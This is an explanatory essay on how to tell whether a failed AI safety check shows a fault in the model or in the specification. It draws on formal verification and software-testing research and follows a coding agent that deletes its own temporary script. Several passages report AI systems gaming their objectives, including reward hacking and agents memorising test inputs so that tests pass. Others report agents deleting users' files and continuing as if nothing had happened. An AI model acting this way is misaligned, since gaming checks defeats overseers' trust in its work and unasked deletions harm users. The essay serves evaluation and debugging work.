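# Deciding whether the model or the specification is wrong after a safety check fails

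## What a failed safety check shows, and what it leaves open

A safety check compares what a system does with its specification, a written statement of what it should do. Engineers run such checks on hardware and railway signalling, and AI developers run them on models before release. The check fails when the system and the specification disagree. The fault is often in the system, but it may be in the specification, which can forbid harmless behaviour or leave out something that matters. If engineers blame the wrong one, they either make a sound system worse to satisfy a bad specification or lose the protection of a sound specification by loosening it to let a bad system through.

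### Intent, specification and system

What people want from a system, what they write down and what the system does can all differ. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) uses the example of a robot that moves a mug. The designer's intent is to have the mug in its new place within a certain time, with the mug and everything around it unbroken. The robot learns from a specification, a mathematical expression that stands in for this intent. The expression might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalise it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. It has no term for a broken mug, so a robot that slams the mug down on time and in the right spot scores well. The paper calls the intent, the expression and the observed behaviour the ideal, design and revealed specifications.

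A check needs something written to compare behaviour with, and writing down the intent only produces another specification. The check therefore compares behaviour with the specification rather than the intent, even though the intent determines whether the result is right.

For example, *A Framework for Counterexample Generation and Exploration* (Chechik and Gurfinkel, 2005) discusses a lift controller and a property (a formal statement about every run of the system) that an engineer might try first. The property is that, from any state, the lift eventually stands on the third floor with its doors open. The intent is presumably that people who call the lift get it. The check can come out in four ways, depending on how the lift behaves.

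| | People would accept the behaviour | People would not accept the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Check fails | Fails wrongly: nobody has called the lift, and it waits on the first floor | Fails rightly: someone on the third floor calls, and the lift never comes |
| Check passes | Passes rightly: the lift answers every call and returns to the third floor after each one | Passes wrongly: the lift keeps visiting the third floor and ignores calls from the second |

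Chechik and Gurfinkel describe the case of the waiting lift. An engineer who sees it may decide that the first floor is special and exempt it, then learn that the lift can also wait on the second. The property should have required the lift to reach the third floor only if someone has asked for it there.

When an AI system fails a safety check because its behaviour is in fact unacceptable, the model is at fault. A specification is at fault if it rejects acceptable behaviour or allows unacceptable behaviour. The model and the specification can also both be wrong, so actual verdicts need finer distinctions than these.

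Even a pass may deserve little trust, because a model can behave safely by accident. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests of language models in small text-based worlds, with one score that the agent could observe and a hidden one for safety. In a world that tested whether an agent lets people interrupt it, models earned high hidden scores because they had misunderstood their surroundings. Those scores give no reason to expect the models to behave acceptably elsewhere.

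### What counts as a failure

In formal verification, engineers give a program, the model checker, a mathematical description of a system and a set of properties. As Debbi (2018), in *Counterexamples in Model Checking*, explains, the properties together form the specification, and the checker decides whether the system satisfies them. Engineers write them in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time; the simplest kind states that something bad never happens. Failure has an exact meaning in this setting. At least one possible run violates a property, and the checker can print that run as a counterexample. (Verification papers call the mathematical description "the model". The word "abstraction" avoids confusion with AI models.)

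An example from Katoen's *Introduction to Model Checking* shows how a counterexample can be surprising. Three small programs run side by side and share a number x. One adds 1 whenever x is below 200, another subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and the third sets x to 0 whenever x equals 200. Together they can bring x to −1, although it seems that x must always stay between 0 and 200. This happens if x is 200 when the subtracting program checks that it is above 0, and the resetting program then sets x to 0 before the subtraction takes place. A checker typically reports such a run only as facts about inputs, outputs and steps, and *Why does it fail?* (2026) points out that engineers must still reconstruct from them the situation in which the error occurred.

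In training, by contrast, the specification is a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and a learning algorithm changes the model to raise the score. The failure here is a trained system that does something nobody wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for behaviour that meets the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top.

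People usually encounter a faulty reward as a good score alongside bad behaviour. Anyone who sees only the score will record a success, so in the terms of the table the check passes wrongly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that points would reflect progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

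Current coding agents show the same pattern when they work towards a set of tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of single features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features as real use would. They scored close to full marks on the visible tests almost everywhere, but much lower on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its search for solutions. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

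That table is a clear case of satisfying the tests instead of doing the task. The rest of the gap is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues treat all of it as reward hacking, but weaker models had larger gaps, which is also what one would expect if they had tried honestly but couldn't make the parts work together. In either case, the visible scores overstated the quality of the work.

In a behavioural test, testers give a model tasks or conversations, and a grader (a program, a person or another AI model) decides whether each output is acceptable. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for instance, the main measure for conversations is whether the model avoided output that the relevant company policy disallows. The policy and the grading rules together are the specification, and a failure is an output that the grader marked as a violation. Software testers have long struggled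 with the grader's task of telling correct behaviour from incorrect, which they call the test oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues note in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that without automation, a human has to decide.

### Why the check cannot settle the question itself

A failed check refutes a combination of claims. Five of them stand behind the expectation that a good system will pass:

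- M: the system behaves as people intend.
- S: the specification accepts all behaviour that people would accept.
- E: the environment assumptions hold, meaning the conditions that the specification takes for granted about the system's surroundings.
- A: the abstraction matches the system.
- T: the checking tool works.

If all five claims are true, the check passes: (M ∧ S ∧ E ∧ A ∧ T) → pass. So if the check fails, at least one of them is false: ¬M ∨ ¬S ∨ ¬E ∨ ¬A ∨ ¬T. We can't tell from logic alone which one is false, although most people reject M first.

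*The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* (Gillies, 1995) traces this argument to the physicist Pierre Duhem. He held in 1904–5 that when an experiment in physics contradicts a prediction, it shows only that at least one of the hypotheses used to make the prediction is wrong. The physicist has to find out by other means which of them to give up.

Stephan Merz warns that an error the checker finds may come from an inaccurate abstraction. In Katoen's three programs, for example, the run that ends at −1 needs a machine that can switch from one program to another between the test and the subtraction. If the real machine carries out both as a single step, it can never produce that run, so the program is fine and the abstraction is wrong. This is a common worry because checkers need a lot of time and memory, and engineers often have to settle for an approximate description of the system.

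Training and behavioural tests usually involve no abstraction of this kind, but they take place in artificial surroundings, which raises a similar doubt. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because its designers had made a false assumption about the simulator's physics. They add that most such assumptions concern details the designer never considered. This makes E hard to examine, because nobody can list the details they overlooked. T is also open to doubt, since verification tools can have bugs and a grader can misjudge an output.

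A failed test shows that a program is incorrect if "correct" means "in agreement with the specification" and the test applies the specification properly. Programmers often use the word in this sense, with good reason, because it lets them get on with the repair. Some would treat a failed test as conclusive. A post in Communications of the ACM says that a successful test brings little information, but an unsuccessful one establishes that the program is definitely not correct. This conclusion takes S and T for granted, which someone who wants to know whether the behaviour was acceptable cannot do, because S is one of the claims in doubt.

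When a check fails, verification engineers routinely consider that either the model or the specification may be wrong. Chechik and Gurfinkel describe debugging as a "Check / Analyze / Fix" loop: check the system against a property, analyse the counterexample to locate the source of the error, then fix whichever is flawed, the property or the description of the system. Katoen gives students much the same instructions, but includes the design itself among the things that may need fixing, and tells them to repeat the whole procedure afterwards.

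According to Chechik and Gurfinkel, when engineers start to verify a system, the error is usually in the property. They also cite earlier work that recommends debugging specifications before looking for real bugs in the system. Their claim comes from experience rather than a count, and it concerns newly written properties. A rule that has already caught many real errors deserves more trust. Still, their view carries some weight because their own method is designed to find errors in systems.

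### A coding agent deletes its own temporary file

A coding agent is an AI model that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Its developer might test it against a one-sentence rule: never delete a file without the user's confirmation. During a task, the agent writes a short script to a temporary file, runs it and deletes the file without asking anyone. The grader marks a violation because no confirmation came before the deletion.

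The sequence is an ordinary one. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) prints a trace in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, had to delete certain files from a software package. The model wrote code to create a file named "temp_task_solver.py", run the function inside it and then remove it. (The benchmark counts the run as a failure for a different reason: the model used the wrong tool to write the file.)

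There are good reasons to have such a rule. OpenAI warns that a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. In July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, in a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (2026), described a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the model was trying to set up a temporary directory by redefining the variable that points to the user's home directory, and it deleted the home directory by mistake. Deletion can therefore go wrong when an agent is handling temporary files. Agents also don't reliably notice the damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) draws on user reports of damage, and in 68% of those that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. All these cases involved harm, so they can't be used to estimate how often a deletion is harmless.

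Published rules differ on deleting a file like this one. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tests AI classifiers that screen an agent's actions before they run. One version of its rule on permanent deletion includes the removal of "generated or temporary files", so the agent's deletion would match it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a mode in which a second model reviews actions. The default rules in that mode block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session began, which would not include a script the agent wrote ten minutes earlier. They do, however, block deleting files in shared temporary directories by wildcard, meaning by a pattern instead of a specific name.

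A one-sentence rule can leave out much of what its writers meant. When Beno gave his classifiers only a sentence per rule, the eight strongest raised false alarms on 12 to 32% of harmless actions. After he added examples of what each rule did and did not cover, one classifier, Jev 1.14, went from 77 false alarms to 12 on the same 252 harmless actions. The actions were synthetic, and his labels for them already followed the longer wording, so these figures don't estimate how often false alarms would occur in daily use.

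The case of the agent and its script is similar. The rule uses the word "never" and makes no exception for temporary files. Whoever wrote it may have intended that, because an agent can be mistaken even when it is sure a file is its own, or may have been thinking only of the user's work. It would also help to know whether the agent verified the path before deleting anything, whether a user was there to confirm, and whether the grader could see who had created the file.

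## The possible verdicts and the order in which to test them

The developer whose agent deleted its own script has one recorded violation and several possible explanations for it. To choose among them, the developer needs a list of possible verdicts and an order in which to test them. The order matters because some tests take far more work than others, and some spoil evidence that other tests need.

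### Six verdicts

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, offer a list to start from. They studied protocols for AI agents, which are published documents that lay down how agents call tools and hand tasks to one another. They turned each document into an abstraction and had a model checker compare it with 11 security principles of their own, such as that an agent may not pass on more permissions than it holds. The checker found violations in 33 of the 55 combinations of protocol and principle. Zheng and Zhang sort each counterexample into one of five verdicts:

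- The protocol document permits the bad run, because the requirement is missing or too weak.
- The document forbids the run, but the software that implements it lets it happen.
- The document is weak and the software is unsafe as well.
- The formalisation introduced an assumption that nothing in the document supports, so the counterexample is an artefact of the abstraction.
- The document does not settle what should happen.

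They give no count for each verdict but report that ambiguity was most common in a protocol that exists only as a white paper.

The list needs two changes before it fits tests of AI models. It omits specifications that are too strict, because Zheng and Zhang treat their own principles as the standard of safety. For example, a rule that forbids an agent to clean up after itself may be too strict. The list also omits errors by the checking tool or grader. Adding these errors brings the total to six verdicts, with excessive strictness counted as a specification fault.

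| Verdict | What is wrong | The deleted file |
|---|---|---|
| Model fault | The behaviour violates intent | The developer wants agents to ask every time, and this one didn't |
| Specification fault | The rule rejects acceptable behaviour or allows unacceptable behaviour | The developer only wanted to protect the user's files |
| Both | The rule and the behaviour both depart from intent | The rule is too broad, and the agent never checks whose file it is deleting |
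| Unsupported assumption | The check relies on something untrue about the system or its surroundings | The rule presupposes a user who can confirm, and the test has none |
| Ambiguity | The text does not settle the case | Nobody decided whether the agent's own files count |
| Grader fault | The tool misjudged the output or worked from a bad record | The user did confirm, in a message that never reached the grader |

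"Both the model and the specification are wrong" should be a separate verdict because fixing one fault can hide the other. If the developer exempts temporary files, the test will pass and nobody will notice that the agent is careless about ownership. If the specification is ambiguous, someone with the authority to decide what the rule means has to do so, because studying the model won't resolve the ambiguity.

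### Whether anyone had stated the requirement

Zheng and Zhang also sort violations by how firmly the protocol document prescribes the behaviour, which technical standards conventionally mark with the words MUST and SHOULD. Under the Model Context Protocol, through which language models call outside tools, servers MUST sanitise what their tools return. The protocol's reference software did no sanitising, which clearly breaches the standard. The same protocol says servers SHOULD make access tokens expire, so a server that doesn't has skipped a recommended safeguard without breaching the standard. The Agent-to-Agent protocol sets no limit on the permissions one agent passes to another. A violation there exposes a gap in the design, and Zheng and Zhang suggest reporting it as a feature request. They keep a separate category for protocols that leave a whole layer, such as the message format,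 underspecified.

The same run can therefore call for different action under different documents. The programmers have a bug to fix if the document forbids what happened, but if the document doesn't cover it, the editors need to consider adding a requirement. The run is equally dangerous in both cases, since an agent that gains permissions it should not have is just as much of a threat when nobody thought to prohibit it.

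The distinction also applies to behavioural tests. If the rule about deletion was in the agent's instructions, the agent disobeyed. If it appeared only in the grader's instructions, the agent broke a rule nobody had given it, and the failure is evidence against the agent only if a sensible agent would have asked anyway.

### Five tests, in order

1. Reproduce the failure.
2. Confirm that the recorded event happened.
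3. Have people who know the intent judge the behaviour without seeing the rule.
4. Look for a reading of the rule that permits the behaviour.
5. Change one element at a time and rerun.

Reproducing the failure comes first because it usually takes little effort, and because later reruns mean little unless one knows how often the failure occurs. Software testers have long dealt with "flaky" tests, which can pass and fail on the same code. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) describes the usual practice, which is to rerun the failed test and ignore the failure if the test now passes. This misses many flaky failures, because a flaky test can fail several times in a row. In earlier research that the paper cites, automatic reruns by Maven, a common build tool, confirmed only 23% of flaky failures as flaky. Reading the test's code can't replace running it, since the code often seems to lack the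 necessary information. That is the apparent reason three language models struggled to identify flaky tests from their code alone in *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026).

It is dangerous to ignore an AI model's failure because it did not recur. The model's output commonly varies from run to run, so a rare failure may still be real. If an agent deletes the wrong file in 5% of runs, the deletion will not appear in ten reruns about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). It takes 59 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The useful result of this step is a failure rate, and zero failures in ten runs does not rule out a real failure.

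The investigators should then check whether the recorded event happened, since every later judgement depends on it. *Efficient Black-Box Fault Localization for System-Level Test Code Using Large Language Models* (Yaraghi, Gharachorlu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example adapted from an industrial test of a video-conferencing system. The test script logs which module each device will join before connecting it. For wireless devices, a mistake in the script then selects a different module from the one logged. The test fails with a signal quality of 125 on a scale that ends at 100. An engineer who trusts the log will probably suspect the conferencing system, although the fault is in the script.

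Mundane causes are also common. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists patterns that usually mean a false alarm, including a crashed test runner, a web server that was down and a badly built stand-in for another component. In formal verification, the corresponding step is to replay the counterexample on the real system, because a run that exists only in the abstraction will not replay. Zheng and Zhang did this with 42 tests on working software.

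The next step is to judge whether the behaviour was intended. The people judging this should see only a description of the behaviour, because those who have just read the rule will tend to answer whether the agent broke it, which the grader has already answered. Becker and colleagues used a similar procedure. Their system writes tests that pass on the old version of a program and fail on the new one, and such a failure may reveal a bug or simply reflect the purpose of the change. They sent the engineer a short message that described how the behaviour had changed and asked whether this was expected. Only an engineer who was surprised needed to look at the test. They chose this procedure to save time, and engineers dismissed intended changes within a few minutes, but it also gets the engineer's opinion before the test can influence it.

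It matters who gives that opinion. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that reads Python code, infers general properties the code should have, and tests them on many generated inputs. Two of the researchers separately judged whether 50 of its bug reports were valid. Their agreement was weak, with a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither could be an expert on every package. One report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent had tested that the date is always a Sunday, which seems indisputable to anyone who doesn't know what the function is for, but some Julian calendar dates failed the test. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because of differences between calendar systems, but conceded that it was confusing.

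The investigators should return to the rule only after the blind judgement, and ask whether some fair reading of it permits the behaviour. If they did this earlier, the judgement would no longer be blind. If the judges accepted the behaviour and a fair reading permits it, the rule is ambiguous or the grader misapplied it. If they accepted it and no fair reading permits it, the rule is too strict. If they rejected it and the rule permits it, the rule is too weak, and the model may be at fault as well.

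*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent of Maaz and colleagues must reproduce each failure, and must also determine whether the program's callers could ever supply the input and whether the property is part of the code's stated behavior. If the input is invalid or the property isn't part of that behavior, the failure is usually a false alarm.

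A determined reader can find a lenient interpretation of almost any rule. One safeguard is to rank the sources of interpretation in advance, as Zheng and Zhang did. They put the text of the requirements first, then data formats, diagrams, the existing software and custom, and they recorded conflicts as ambiguities instead of quietly resolving them. Ranking the existing software low is sensible because otherwise whatever the system already does becomes evidence of what it ought to do.

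Reruns with a single change come last because they take the most work and because the earlier steps suggest what to change. If an investigator rewords both the rule and the task and the failure disappears, either change could be the reason. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) applies this method to tests that fail on a modified program. It runs the same test on the original program, and if the test fails there too, the test was badly made. It also checks that the test reached the modified lines, since otherwise the modification can't explain the failure. At Meta, according to *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), a bot searches recent code changes for the one that made a test start failing.

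Such experiments can identify what changed the result, but not whether that change was a mistake. If a test passes on the old version and fails on the new one, the test may be out of date or the new version may have a bug. The reruns give the same results in both cases, so someone still has to judge what behaviour was intended.

### The deleted temporary file

Suppose the developer repeats the task 20 times and the agent deletes its script in 18 of the runs. The behaviour is consistent, so it is worth investigating. The developer then compares the disk before and after a run and searches the whole transcript for a confirmation. If the delete command had failed and left the script in place, or if the user had agreed in a message that the grader never received, the grader would be at fault and the original report would need correcting. In this case the script is gone, nothing else has changed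 and nobody confirmed the deletion.

The developer now asks the people responsible for the agent whether a program did what they want when it wrote a short script to a temporary directory, ran it and removed it. Suppose they say yes, provided that the program had identified the script as its own. This condition is useful because the rule contains nothing like it and the test did not check it.

The developer then finds two readings of the rule that might permit the deletion. "A file" could mean one of the user's files, and a request to leave the directory tidy could count as confirmation. Other documents may help the developer choose between them. The narrower meaning of "a file" has some support if the developer's other guidance separates files that existed before the session from those the agent created, as Anthropic's default rules for Claude Code do. It has very little support if someone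 added the word "never" after an agent mistook a user's file for its own.

The most informative rerun changes only the contents of the directory. Before the task begins, the developer puts a user's file there under the name the agent usually picks for its script. If the agent notices the file and chooses another name, it is keeping track of ownership, and only the rule needs repair. If it overwrites the file and then deletes it, the agent has a real fault, which the original test caught by luck when it flagged something harmless. The verdict is then "both", because the agent and the rule both need repair. In a separate rerun, the developer can add the rule to the agent's instructions, if it wasn't there, to see whether the agent obeys it.

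### How often the test is to blame

Few teams can go through all five steps for every failure, so it helps to know how likely a fault in the test is before starting. Let f be the share of test items that are faulty, and suppose that a faulty item always produces a failure. Let q be the share of sound items that the model fails. Then the probability that a given failure is the test's fault is

f / (f + (1 − f)q).

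In a test of 1,000 items with f = 5%, 50 items are faulty and all of them fail. A model that fails 10% of the 950 sound items adds 95 failures, so faulty items cause 50 of the 145 failures, or about 34%. A better model that fails only 2% of the sound items adds 19, so faulty items cause 50 of the 69 failures, or about 72%. The test is the same in both cases, but the better model makes fewer mistakes, so faulty items account for a larger share of its failures.

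| Faulty items (f) | Model fails 10% of sound items | 2% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 34% | 67% |
| 5% | 34% | 72% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% | 85% | 96% |

The share of failures caused by faulty tests varies widely in industrial software. Yaraghi and colleagues cite research on five automotive control units in which 27 to 53% of test failures came from errors in the tests or their specifications. In two sets of tests at Huawei, faulty or obsolete scripts caused 27 to 46% of failures. *Easy over Hard* (2024) reports a much lower share at another company, where 11.7% of 7,159 hand-labelled logs of failed tests traced back to test scripts and 63.7% to real bugs, with most of the rest due to the test environment. A team therefore can't use another project's f and has to audit a sample of its own items, as auditors of AI benchmarks do.

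The formula also assumes that every faulty item produces a failure and that faults are scattered at random, and these assumptions often fail. Some faulty items let bad behaviour pass. If only half of them produce a failure, the 72% falls to about 57%, and the other half go unnoticed because nobody investigates passes. Faults can also cluster. If all 50 faulty items came from one badly worded template about deleting files, the test would be at fault for most failures in that group and the model for every failure elsewhere, so the 72% average would be misleading for both groups. *230,439 Test Failures Later* found that flaky failures are extremely repetitive and often match failures of other tests, so it is worth grouping similar failures before applying any average.

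The most serious misuse of these odds would be to dismiss failures because the test is probably faulty. In the example with 69 failures, 19 are real, and one of those could be a deleted home directory. At Meta, Becker and colleagues contacted engineers about 41 suspicious changes, and 8 (19.5%) turned out to be real bugs. Dismissing all 41 would have been right about four times out of five, but 4 of the 8 bugs would have caused serious failures in production.

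A base rate is better used to decide which failures to examine first than to dismiss one. *PROBE* (2026), which concerns a benchmark of software bugs, sets a stricter standard for dismissal. A reviewer who wants to drop a reported bug must find decisive evidence, such as an existing check in the code or a statement of what the project supports. The rules deliberately exclude the argument that a fix changes no observable behaviour, because reviewers who believe this have often read only part of the fix. A bug kept by mistake leaves one flagged record in the benchmark, whereas a real bug removed without proof is lost for good. The stakes in a safety test are usually higher, and a similar standard would require more than a feeling that the agent's deletion was harmless.

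### Sorting bugs from obsolete tests automatically

Software engineers have tried for years to automate the decision about whether the program or the test is wrong when a test fails. They usually have to deal with obsolete tests, which were right for an earlier version of the program. *What Causes My Test Alarm?* (2017) describes early attempts. In 2013, Hao and colleagues used measurements of the test's complexity and the program's execution to classify failures of small unit tests as program defects or obsolete tests. Such measurements are hard to collect in large systems. Testers at the partner company in the 2017 paper had written text-matching rules to sort failures by cause, but these were right only 20 to 30% of the time.

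Language models can read the code, the test and the description of a change together, but they have biases. The model in *REACCEPT* (2024), a system for updating obsolete tests, tended to treat any change to a program as making the related tests obsolete. In safety checking, the same bias would lead it to blame the check whenever a modified system failed. Yaraghi and colleagues used a language model to locate the faulty code in test scripts, and the correct block was among its first three suggestions 81% of the time. But every script in their data was already known to be faulty, so this accuracy applies only once someone has established that the test is to blame.

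Becker and colleagues studied the harder question of whether a failure reveals a bug at all. They gave several language models the test, its output, the code change and its apparent purpose. On 600 failures, the models' most confident dismissals were correct more than 98% of the time. Almost all the failures were false alarms, however, so a program that dismissed everything would also have scored well, as the researchers point out. The models also reduced human review by about 70%, which is the more useful result. The researchers believe this lost no real bugs, based on their experience with the discarded cases. A separate program with fixed rules agreed with the language models about as often as chance would predict. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that the two methods pick up different evidence, though some of the disagreement could be noise.

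Maaz and colleagues let their agent decide whether each failure was a bug or a false alarm. When it judged a failure to be a false alarm, it revised the test and tried again. It reported the rest as bugs. Of the 50 reports that the researchers reviewed, 56% were valid, with a 95% confidence interval of 42 to 70%. Among the 21 reports that a language model had given the highest score, 18 were valid. These figures cover only the failures that the agent reported, so they don't measure how many real bugs it dismissed as false alarms.

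Naziri and colleagues later ran the same agent with newer models on ten large programs, including databases and compilers, and sent 180 reports to the maintainers. Other people had already reported 44 of the bugs. Of the remaining 136, maintainers have confirmed 65, rejected 3 and not yet answered 68. Almost every answered report was therefore right, but maintainers may well answer the clearest reports first, so the final share could be lower.

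## Formal verification: reading a counterexample, and cases in which the property was wrong

Formal verification makes the developer's problem more exact. The rule about deletion becomes a formula, and the failure becomes a specific run that makes the formula false. Engineers can also check things that other methods rarely let them check, such as whether any system could satisfy the formula. They still have to judge, without a proof, whether the formula expresses what they wanted.

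### The deletion rule as a formula

Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020), in *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, used temporal-logic operators that look into the past to formalise requirements for aircraft software. Time advances in steps, φ stands for any statement, and three operators are enough here:

- Y φ ("yesterday"): φ held at the previous step.
- O φ ("once"): φ holds now or held at some earlier step.
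- H φ ("historically"): φ holds now and held at every earlier step.

The developer's rule is that whenever a deletion occurs, a confirmation came earlier. For each file f, this becomes:

H (delete(f) ⇒ O confirm(f))

The arrow means "if … then", so the formula requires nothing at a step where the agent deletes nothing. Writing the formula already involves decisions, such as whether to include the file name f. Without f, a confirmation for one file would permit the agent to delete every other file later in the session, because "once" never expires. Even with f, a user's confirmation for a file still permits the agent to delete it an hour later, after the agent has filled it with new work.

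Let s be the agent's temporary script. The counterexample has four steps:

| Step | Event | delete(s) | O confirm(s) | delete(s) ⇒ O confirm(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user sets a task | false | false | true |
| 1 | The agent creates s | false | false | true |
| 2 | The agent runs s | false | false | true |
| 3 | The agent deletes s | true | false | **false** |

The formula becomes false at step 3 and stays false, because no later confirmation can change what happened.

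Real counterexamples can contain thousands or millions of variables, and *Why does it fail?* describes a way to pick out the few that matter. The method looks for facts that, if reversed, would make the formula true. Here the deletion and the missing confirmation both qualify, and the method chooses between them using a measure of interest that depends on the application. If the engineer has rated confirmations higher, the explanation is that nobody confirmed. Neither explanation includes step 1, because the formula doesn't refer to file creation, even though step 1 is the best evidence in the trace that the rule is too strict.

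An engineer therefore has to read the whole trace, including events that the formula ignores. Different facts point to different verdicts:

| What the trace shows | Verdict it suggests |
|---|---|
| The agent created the file earlier in the session | Specification fault: the rule is too strict |
| The file existed before the session began | Model fault |
| The agent created the file, but deletes it with a pattern that could also match the user's files | Both |
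| The trace has no step at which a user could reply | Unsupported assumption about the surroundings |
| Two consecutive steps are impossible on the real computer | Unsupported assumption in the abstraction |
| The session log contains a confirmation that is missing from the trace | Fault in the checking tool or its record |
| The user asked for a tidy folder and gave no separate confirmation | Ambiguity |

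A trace can contain these facts only if the abstraction includes them. If the abstraction includes only deletion and confirmation events, deleting the agent's script and deleting the user's thesis produce identical counterexamples.

### Whether the real system can produce the run

A counterexample is spurious if the abstraction allows the run but the real system can't produce it. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property being checked, that the light always eventually turns red again, is true of this light. To save memory, the abstraction merges green and yellow into one state called "go". Since green leads to yellow, "go" leads to itself, and the checker finds a run in which the light shows red once and then "go" forever.

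Their procedure detects and removes such runs automatically:

1. Build a coarse abstraction that allows every run of the real system and perhaps some others.
2. Check the property. If it holds for the abstraction, it holds for the real system too.
3. If the checker finds a counterexample, try to match it step by step with a run of the real system. If a match exists, report the counterexample.
4. If no match exists, find where the matching breaks down, split the merged state there, and return to step 2.

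For the traffic light, the first "go" can be green and the second yellow, but a third "go" has no match because yellow leads to red. The procedure splits "go" into its two colours, which removes the false alarm. The guarantee in step 2 applies to properties about all possible runs, such as "the light always turns red again". Clarke and colleagues tried the method on a Fujitsu hardware design of about 10,000 lines that two versions of an existing checker couldn't handle. After three refinements, the method found a subtle error in the design.

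Checking the deletion rule could produce a spurious counterexample in the same way. Suppose the abstraction merges "the agent has asked the user" and "the user has agreed" into one state. The checker can then print a run in which the agent asks and deletes the file before the user answers, even if the real program blocks the command until the user agrees. The developer would need to separate the two states in the abstraction without changing the agent or the rule.

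In the developer's own case, the deletion happened in 18 of 20 real runs, so the counterexample is not spurious.

A counterexample can also rely on inputs that the system would never receive in its actual environment. *FVDebug* (Bai, Bany Hamad, et al., 2025) reports a case from a proprietary chip design of more than half a million lines. In the counterexample, a queue overflowed because requests kept arriving after it was full. The verification setup had no constraint on an input signal, so the checker could send requests that violated the protocol for that input. The recommended fix was to add the missing constraint.

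Adding an assumption about the environment to remove a counterexample is sound only if something in the real environment enforces that assumption. Otherwise, the engineer has made the checker ignore a run that can happen. For example, a developer could remove an agent's counterexample by assuming that a user always confirms within a minute, but agents often work while nobody is watching.

### Comparing failing runs with passing ones

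When a counterexample is real, engineers want to know which of its steps mattered. In *What Went Wrong*, Groce and Visser use a model checker to search for other runs that reach the same error from the same point in the program, and for runs that pass through that point without an error. They then list the steps that occur in every failing run and in no passing run.

In one example, a program may take a lock on each pass through a loop, and if it does, it adds 1 to a counter. If the counter isn't zero, the program releases the lock. It then subtracts 1 from the counter on every pass, although it should do this only after releasing the lock. In the failing run, the program skips the lock on the first pass, and the counter falls to −1. It skips the lock again on the second pass, but because the counter isn't zero, it releases a lock it doesn't hold.

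The search found two failing and two passing runs. Three steps distinguished the failing runs from the passing ones: the program skipped the lock, subtracted 1 and repeated the loop. Together, these steps almost fully explain the bug.

Another of their programs was supposed to sort four numbers a, b, c and d. The order of steps gave little help here, so they compared values instead. In all the failing runs, c started smaller than both a and b. The program moved c past b but never compared it with a afterwards.

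The same comparison is less useful for the deletion rule. Among runs in which the agent deletes a file, all the passing ones contain a confirmation and all the failing ones lack it, which the developer could have learned from the formula. Comparing two failing runs is more useful, one in which the agent deletes its own script and one in which it deletes the user's file. If the people responsible accept the first and reject the second, the formula leaves out a distinction that their intent depends on.

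Groce and Visser's method shortens the list of facts to consider, but it uses the property to define success and failure.

### Whether any system could satisfy the property

A specification can be so demanding that no system can meet it. In *Debugging Formal Specifications Using Simple Counterstrategies*, Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem (2009) distinguish two checks for this. A specification is satisfiable if at least one run satisfies it, and realizable if a system can satisfy it whatever inputs arrive, choosing each output without knowing future inputs.

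Some requirements can be satisfied by individual runs but not guaranteed by any system, because a system doesn't control its inputs and can't use future ones. An example is the requirement that the output now must equal the input at the next step. Many runs satisfy it, and any input sequence known in advance has a suitable output sequence. But no system can guarantee it, since each output would depend on an input that hasn't arrived yet.

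A developer might require the agent to get confirmation before every deletion and to leave the temporary directory empty at the end of each task. If a task can't be done without a temporary file, these requirements are satisfiable, because the user may confirm the deletion, but they aren't realizable, because the user may stay silent. Any agent must then break one of them. The fault is in the specification or its assumptions, and the developer can establish this without running the agent.

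The deletion rule alone is realizable, because an agent that never deletes anything satisfies it, but a realizable rule can still be much too strict.

Engineers often find it hard to believe that a specification is unrealizable, since they had a working system in mind when they wrote it. Könighofer and colleagues let them test it in a game against a tool. The tool plays the environment and chooses the inputs, while the engineer plays the system and chooses the outputs. The tool has a winning strategy, so the engineer always loses, but how they lose reveals the conflict. The easiest case to understand is a fixed sequence of inputs that defeats every response. In the sequence that defeats the developer's two requirements, the user never answers.

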